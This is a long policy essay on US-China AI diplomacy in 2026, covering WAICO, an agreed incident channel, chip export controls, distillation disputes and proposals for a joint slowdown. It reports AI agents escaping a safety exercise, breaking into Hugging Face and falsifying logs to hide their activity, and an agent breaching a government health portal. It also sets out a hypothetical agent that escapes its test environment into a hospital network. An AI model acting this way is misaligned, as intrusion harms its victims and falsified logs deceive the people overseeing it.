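Chinese officials present this record as a campaign for inclusive governance centred on the UN. China's votes mostly fit that description. It backed the scientific panel when the United States opposed it, and it has asked since 2023 for developing countries to have a larger say. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. China started WAICO as a separate organisation even though it advocates for the UN and every UN member can attend the Global Dialogue. The best explanation is that the Dialogue is only a meeting, while poorer countries also want training, equipment and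 people to run them.

Critics think China wants influence and markets, and that it prefers bodies that place no limits on it. Their best evidence is WAICO's work on standards. Suppose a health ministry trains its staff on a Chinese open-weight model, then requires its suppliers to meet a WAICO standard based on that model. Chinese companies would already comply, but an American company would have to adapt its product. The Business Times similarly argues that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority.

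Russia is another founder, and one of its deputy prime ministers, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, according to the news agency Interfax (2026). China has far more to sell. Xinhua puts the country's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025.

These explanations are compatible. Western governments also combine aid with exports, and a country that receives useful training may not care why China paid for it. The critics have the better case in doubting that China would accept rules it did not write and could not block, since it has so far supported only UN governance bodies that have no power over it. They should apply the same test to Washington, which wrote a nonbinding UN resolution in 2024 and has since refused even some nonbinding texts.

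WAICO's early decisions should provide better evidence about the charge of self-interest. That charge would be much weaker if China let its own models undergo safety tests designed by other members, or let a foreigner run the organisation and choose its staff. The charge would be hard to deny if the organisation's standards turned out to be translations of existing Chinese ones.

### What China accepts and avoids, and what nobody has asked of it

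China readily accepts statements of principle, scientific assessments that don't prescribe policy, help for developing countries and voluntary work on standards. At Bletchley it also accepted a frank description of catastrophic risk. It avoids detailed commitments on military AI and declined to sign the Seoul statement on thresholds. It has not explained that refusal in detail, and may have objected either to the thresholds themselves or to a process that Western governments led.

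China also insists on sovereignty, and has never suggested that an outside body should be able to overrule it on AI. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that China and Russia dominate, has agreed to coordinate AI rules and standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", in the translation Geopolitechs published in *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Members offer resources for one another's AI projects voluntarily.

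But no government has formally proposed such a body to China. None of the texts in the table would have capped the compute used in training, opened data centres to inspectors or made a company wait for foreign approval before releasing a model. China took no part in negotiating the one binding treaty devoted to AI and human rights, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024. The United States signed it under Biden. The convention lets governments exempt national security and also has no inspectors.

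China's record therefore shows little about how it would respond to a serious request to limit AI development. Its refusal of some weaker commitments is a reason for doubt, but nobody has offered it a strong one that would also bind the United States. Since 2023 Beijing has called for a system that tests AI according to risk, and other governments could more easily make the smaller request that it let outside experts test Chinese companies' closed models.

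## What Washington and Beijing have agreed between themselves

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. American officials also said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The two governments have signed no treaty on AI, and nothing they have announced limits what their companies may train. Most of these commitments take up only a sentence or two in statements that each government wrote separately.

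| Meeting | Result on AI | Form and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views, with no agreement | Each government published its own account |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments published it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No clear commitment | Each government published its own account of the summit |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments published it, in different words |
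| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it on television |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them in California the previous November. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side, joined by officials from the agencies that oversee science, industry and the internet. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said its delegation had objected to American technology restrictions. In August the two governments discussed a second round, but they did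 not hold one before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry published the same point. Washington conceded little, because the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022. The commitment was new for China, which had suspended arms-control talks only months earlier in response to American weapons sales to Taiwan.

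The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to act might have little choice but to rely on it. The two leaders also said countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but they did not say what that would rule out.

### A vague result in Beijing

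Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have used since. It is unclear whether they agreed on anything specific about AI. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the two countries, a modest claim from a Chinese institution with good reason to praise the summit. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the newly announced consultation channels would achieve.

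The summit also created a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts on "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations interprets that phrase as excluding the hardest subjects, including AI and advanced chips. Four months later, however, the two governments began discussing AI through their trade negotiators.

### The September agreement

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, five days before the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. They discussed tariffs and trade, and the last sentence of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) adds that they also discussed AI. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting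 channel* reports that officials also talked about sharing information on AI risks.

The White House published the result late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are three sentences long and nearly identical. They differ in a few places:

| | White House | Chinese government |
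|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump was less definite, writing on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry said China "respects the US side's wording", and the Chinese text kept "AI" throughout.

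The difference in names will do no harm as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But if the federal definition Trump has ordered is narrow, Beijing might treat an accident with an ordinary chatbot or a hacking tool as an AI incident while Washington does not treat it as an SI incident.

The two governments also seem to count the meetings differently. China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description leaves out the Geneva meeting, which diplomats had arranged through another channel. Yet on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department,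 Wallstreetcn reported.

Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry, which led the Chinese team in Geneva, is no longer in charge. Bessent and He meet often and report directly to their presidents, but neither runs an army, an intelligence service or a laboratory that tests AI. Talks that depend on trade negotiators may also stop if the trade negotiations do. In September, the two countries extended their tariff truce by only two months, so it will expire in January 2027 unless they renew it.

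Washington has also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The two governments could still exchange warnings, but this position makes it harder for American officials to use the talks to negotiate common rules, even if Chinese officials proposed them.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI dialogue among the eight outcomes. It also reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but it does not connect the memorandum to the AI dialogue. If an AI system caused a military incident, officials would therefore have to decide which channel to use.

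### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to "guard against safety risks of artificial intelligence" and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account attributes this statement only to Xi and does not report that Trump agreed. It also does not mention weapons or armed forces.

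The next day, Bessent gave the American channel CNBC a more specific account. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

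Bessent's two phrases would have very different effects. The first would require a human to take part when a drone chooses which truck to hit, because that is a military decision. The second might not, because a single strike on a truck is hardly a major military action. He later said the agreement meant that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, which is closer to the second phrase. Being "involved" is also a weaker requirement than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised in Lima, since an officer who presses a button whenever the computer recommends it is involved but may not be in control.

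Xi probably agreed to something like what Bessent described, because he has said repeatedly that AI should stay under human control. He is less likely to have accepted a detailed limit, since China has refused to endorse the last two international texts on military AI. The understanding covers far more military activity than the Lima statement, but it is a weaker commitment because nobody has published an agreed text.

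Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. He agrees with the presidents' aim and said that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. It would be useful for the new dialogue to work through such scenarios, which would also show whether the two armies agree on what counts as a major military action.

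### The round due in November

Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and specialists expected the next round around the same time. In a caption published on 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin still described that round as due in November. The caption accompanied an opinion article by Abiri, who proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

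United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a round of talks for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. Officials were still settling the agenda and deciding who would take part. It remains unclear whether the meeting took place or who attended. Trump and Xi could next take up the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

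The experts VOA interviewed would have counted even a short meeting as a success if the two sides had described recent incidents, their safety practices and the risks that worried them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution did not expect a breakthrough, but thought a modest agreement could be a basis for later ones.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The incident channel would have to work in four steps:

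1. The company notices, finds out what the agent has done and reports it to the US government.
2. American officials compare the incident with a threshold that both countries have accepted, and decide whether to pass it on.
3. Trained staff tell their Chinese counterparts which networks the agent has reached, whether it is still active and how to stop it.
4. The Chinese side confirms that it has received the warning, protects the hospital and asks for any details it still needs.

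Without the warning, Chinese officials who found an American AI system inside a hospital might reasonably conclude that the United States had attacked it. The warning would give them a reason to investigate before they retaliated. Officials who discovered the intrusion themselves could also use the channel to ask Washington whether it was an accident.

No one has announced the threshold for the second step. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If the threshold is too low, staff will spend their time on trivial faults and each country will learn a lot about the other's weaknesses. If it is limited to threats to national security, as in the American proposal, officials may argue about whether an incident at one hospital qualifies while the agent spreads to other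 hospitals.

Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning system is much better suited to accidents, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it. A government might still warn about an attack by criminals within its borders. Sisson also told VOA that news of an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The warning system would therefore need a fast way to reach the presidents, as well as technical staff to handle ordinary cases.

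Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests those staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI, which already tests frontier models, is an obvious American choice. China's safety institutes form a loose network, so Beijing would have to choose one office and give it authority to speak for the others. China's national computer emergency response centre might be suitable, since it handles network attacks and helped write the country's guidance on AI risks.

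### Where it could fail

An AI company might not know what its own system has done. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI dated the attack to 11–13 July and said it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been Chinese, Beijing would have had a week to reach its own conclusion about who was responsible. Agents have already crossed borders. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

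A company that does know may have no duty to tell its national government. The White House Accord does not require it to. A 2025 California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but those reports go to a state emergency office. China's national reporting rule is stricter but is written for network incidents.

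Officials might also hold back what they know. To explain how to stop the agent in the hospital, American staff may have to reveal how it got in, and Chinese intelligence could then try the same method on other networks. If Washington removes those details, the warning may be of little use to the hospital even if it arrives quickly. The two sides could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on the minimum facts each warning should include, such as the addresses of the affected computers and the time the intrusion began.

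The other side might also not answer. The United States and China set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008, but these crisis lines have a poor record. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said that when Washington had used its hotlines to China, they had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

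These failures were more political than technical. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and it restored them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The regular meetings on preventing accidents at sea and in the air, which were among those cancelled, were running normally again by November 2026, when officers from both countries spent three days in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). An AI channel could easily work well until a crisis over Taiwan and then be cancelled too, when mistaking an accident for an attack would be most dangerous.

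Triolo is more hopeful and thinks a channel could stay useful when tensions are high, and there is some reason to agree. In the earlier cases, Washington mostly wanted an explanation or a promise of restraint, and Beijing could put pressure on it by staying silent. If Washington warned Beijing about an AI agent in Chinese hospitals, ignoring the warning would mainly harm China. But Beijing has this incentive to answer only when the United States gives the warning. If the agent belonged to a Chinese company, Washington would be waiting for Beijing to call, and Beijing might prefer to say nothing.

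The two sides could exchange test messages every week and time the replies, which would show whether the line works before anyone needs it. Fast replies matter more than they did with aircraft and balloons, because an agent can move through a network in minutes. A reply the next morning might still prevent retaliation, but it would come too late to protect the hospital.

### Talks outside government

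Unofficial meetings have already done some of the preparatory work for officials. Specialists from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have compared how each country understands common AI terms, which is useful because officials have yet to define an incident. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023.

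A third group, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading Chinese and Western scientists. It drew up the red lines in Beijing in March 2024. In Venice that September, it proposed that national AI safety authorities agree on how to report incidents to one another and what to do in an emergency. The proposal also included registering models and setting warning signs that would trigger a response, which took it well beyond the plan the two governments announced two years later.

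General political exchanges contribute less to agreement on AI. The Communist Party's International Department hosted American politicians, business figures and strategists in Beijing on 12 November 2026, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) does not mention AI.

Unofficial experts can't commit their governments to anything, so they can more easily discuss hypothetical accidents without appearing to admit to real ones. Some of the Chinese participants also advise the state, so their conclusions have a good chance of reaching officials. Bessent and He will need help from such experts if they have to settle the details of an incident channel in meetings that also cover tariffs.

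## Chip controls and the terms proposed for a joint slowdown

New American rules limiting how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad were due to take effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury Department, which leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rules. The United States was therefore cutting China's access to AI chips while asking it to cooperate on AI safety. This conflict is an obstacle to a joint slowdown, because China is unlikely to accept limits on its AI if it believes they are meant to keep it weak.

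### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. A company that wants to sell a listed chip to China needs a licence, which BIS can refuse. The rules also cover many chips made outside the United States, since nearly all advanced chips depend on American software, designs or machines. TSMC in Taiwan therefore can't freely make advanced AI chips for Huawei.

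BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips need one too, because a buyer could link many of them together.

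Controls on chipmaking machines limit which chips China can make itself. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and produces more faulty chips.

| Date | Change in American policy |
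|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Wider limits, covering chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more types of machine |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced |
| April to August 2025 | Licences required for Nvidia's H20, then granted for a share of revenue |
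| December 2025 to January 2026 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed case by case |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in overseas data centres |

In 2022 BIS restricted only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. BIS restricted those versions too a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of just under 2,400.

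President Biden's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for 18 countries. It would also have controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it but kept the existing controls on China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

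In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. An H200 has more than six times the computing power of an H20. Chinese companies have ordered few of them, even though China is short of compute. This is most likely because Beijing has pressed them to buy Chinese chips, even weaker ones, so that Washington can't cut off their supply again.

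### The rules on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could often rent them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

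According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover remote access to computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In May 2025, BIS warned only that training a model for a Chinese company could be a sign of a forbidden military use.

Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. The two figures are consistent because Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the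 TPP of an H100.

BIS wrote the rule to block several workarounds. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that linked data centres count as one, and that a supplier can't claim ignorance if a data centre refuses to identify its customers. A foreign data centre also needs permission if it later begins renting chips it has already installed to a Chinese company above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, because Washington thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

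The limit still allows serious work. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take a little over seven months to do as much computing as Epoch AI estimates went into Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and more than 50 years to match its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. A Chinese company could also rent from several unconnected data centres, each below the limit. The Vanguard USA adds that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people are shown and are a large part of ByteDance's business.

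The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, so a company that loses business could challenge the rule in court.

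China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response, VOA reported. Xi still met Trump two days later.

### The dispute over distillation

Besides acquiring chips, AI developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. In early September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*.

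The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. But this doesn't answer the American complaint that Chinese companies took abilities from other firms' models without permission. The agencies also have an interest in the dispute, since they work for a government that wants its companies to stay ahead.

Distillation makes chip controls less effective, because copying part of a model's ability takes less compute than developing it independently. It also affects how dangerous it would be for the United States to slow down alone. A developer can use distillation to approach a stronger model, but can't easily get far ahead of it that way. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese companies too if they depend heavily on the outputs of American models, but they could keep going if they depend mainly on their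 own research, as DeepSeek's published methods suggest that company often does.

### Whether the controls help Washington bargain

One argument for the controls is that they give Washington something to trade, and the Trump administration has already used them this way. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which China dominates. That November the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its controls to companies half-owned by blacklisted firms, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. Washington got minerals and revenue from these deals, but no promise about AI safety.

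Such a trade only works if China wants what Washington is offering. The few orders for H200s suggest that finished chips are now worth less to Beijing than American officials might expect. High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines would be worth more, because they would help China make its own AI chips. They would also be risky to supply, since Chinese factories would keep the machines if the agreement collapsed. Finished chips are easier to supply in instalments, and each delivery could depend on evidence that China had kept its promises.

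Beijing would also have to believe that any relief would last. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The administration is still divided over chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department and several others had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company, but that the decision belonged to Commerce. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributes the new rental rule to the controversy that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign a few days earlier. If Doshi is right, the rule was not designed as a bargaining tool. But since the Treasury helped write it and runs the dialogue, Bessent could still offer to relax it.

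Opponents of the controls argue that they convince Beijing that American talk of safety is really about containment. Chinese officials do describe it that way, and the security minister, Chen Yixin, listed foreign technology restrictions among his six AI risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute.

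The controls haven't prevented easier forms of cooperation. China signed the Bletchley Declaration about two weeks after the US tightened its chip rules in October 2023. It agreed to the incident channel in the same month as the distillation advisory, and Xi discussed human control of AI with Trump three days after BIS announced the rental rule. China might also complain of containment without believing it, because the complaint helps in arguments with other countries.

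Those agreements required little of China, but a limit on development would probably apply to chips or computing power, which American policy already tries to deny China. Beijing could reasonably ask whether Washington wanted to prevent a catastrophe or to enforce its existing controls on more respectable grounds. The controls are therefore only a modest obstacle to talks, but they would seriously impede a joint slowdown unless Washington were willing to relax some of them as part of the deal.

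### What the main proposals offer China

Several people have proposed more specific terms. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive published a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) had already set out a draft treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI. The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has suggested that the two governments agree on terms for AI risks and on graded levels of response. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on deterrence.

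| Proposal | What it asks of China | What China would get |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow down without access to the best American chips | Less danger from American AI |
| Employees' letter | Help to develop ways of controlling the pace | A say in how those methods work |
| Scher and colleagues | Stop large training runs and accept monitoring | An equal seat on the governing council, and a halt to American advances |
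| Liu Chong | Agree on risk terms and response levels | Less chance of a misunderstanding |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Give up any attempt at dominance through AI | The ability to deter an American attempt |

The hardest problem for each slowdown proposal is explaining why the trailing country would agree to stay behind, or why the leading country would give up its lead.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

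Amodei's view changed because of two developments in the summer of 2026. AI had begun to speed up the creation of its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

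1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

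Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. Amodei also set out four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he modeled on the Cold War talks on limiting missiles.

He also wanted the United States to stay ahead. He called for it to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to act against smuggling and remote access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted better protection against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

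Amodei has a practical reason to combine a slowdown with controls. If American companies slow down alone, they can delay dangerous AI by no more than their lead before China passes them. Suppose they lead by seven months and cut their speed in half while Chinese companies continue as before. After 14 months the lead would be gone, and American models would be seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that an American pause might gain about six months. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", so he needs China either to slow down voluntarily or to be unable to keep up.

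NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that Anthropic's CEO told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. Chip controls ease that dilemma by extending the American lead. But they also give China less reason to agree to a slowdown, because China would be accepting a gap that Washington was trying to widen.

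China has one good reason to consider the plan. If AI is about to accelerate its own development, the country with most of the world's compute will probably pull further ahead. A joint slowdown that held the gap at seven months might suit Beijing better than a race in which the gap grew. But for this offer to be credible, Washington would have to promise not to use the pause to increase its lead, perhaps by freezing its controls at their current level. Amodei has proposed nothing like that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also described stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", so the top level of his own scheme looks more like a theoretical possibility than an offer.

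The New Indian Express goes further, using Roussel and colleagues' model of the race to argue that China would stop racing only if it came to fear a catastrophe more, not because its chip supply was cut. The model supports part of this criticism, because a wide gap gives the follower more reason to race while the leader pauses. But Amodei's controls would also make it harder for the follower to take advantage of the pause. The criticism is strongest if China can make enough of its own chips, or distil enough from American models, to keep racing despite the controls.

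### How Beijing answered

China's commerce ministry said the essay was more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. It also argued that leaving China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI everywhere.

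Chinese companies will keep building powerful models, and they may repeat American mistakes if they don't learn from them. An accident with one of these models could harm Americans. The United States could share safety research and warnings without selling China chips, so this risk is a better argument for sharing information than for lifting export controls.

The Global Times also quoted three Chinese specialists. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said Amodei accepted that he needed China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which gives it a commercial interest in restricting them. Amodei's warning may still be true, but that interest makes Anthropic a poor choice to deliver it in Beijing. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI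 as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

Liu's remark may explain why a ministry replied to a private company's essay as if it were American policy. The reply seemed excessive in September, but less so two months later, when Washington restricted remote access to chips, as Amodei had asked. There is no sign that his essay caused the rule.

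In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci suggests that Amodei should have stressed what both countries stand to lose, since calling China a "grave danger" makes negotiation harder. Gentler language might make it easier for Chinese officials to discuss the plan in public, but it would not change the terms, and Beijing objected mainly to the chip restrictions.

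### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories, argues that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026). According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asks the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

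Neither country would have to give up its position to start this work. American and Chinese engineers could develop a way to prove what a chip has been computing, for example, before their governments decided whether to limit anything. Joining early would let China check the method for hidden weaknesses and make sure it protected Chinese secrets. The United States would also have a reason to include China, since Beijing is unlikely to trust a monitoring system that only Americans designed.

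The letter leaves the difficult bargaining for later, and a government might refuse to help build the tools because it expects to be pressured into using them. Still, the request is realistic because Washington and Beijing don't first have to agree on how great the danger is. The signatures also weaken the claim that the whole industry wants to go as fast as possible, though employees can't make commitments for their companies, nor companies for the government.

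### A ban led by both countries

Scher and colleagues ask for much more. Their draft would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, in the sense of AI far more capable than humans, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades. The main limits are on the total computing used to train a model:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
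- Smaller runs would need neither.

GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 21 times as much computing as the higher limit allows. Even DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal to train. People could continue to use existing models. Because better methods can produce a stronger model with the same computing, the draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

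Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could pass the lower limit in under three weeks. The American rental rule lets a Chinese company use about 47 times as many chips in one data centre without a licence. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

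The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governed the agreement, and could later admit others. They would use their influence to bring in other countries, sharing benefits with those that joined and imposing sanctions on those that refused. The coalition would also control exports of chips and manufacturing equipment, and would "disrupt" attempts to build superintelligence if necessary. Scher and colleagues think this is essential, because the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the two leaders stopped.

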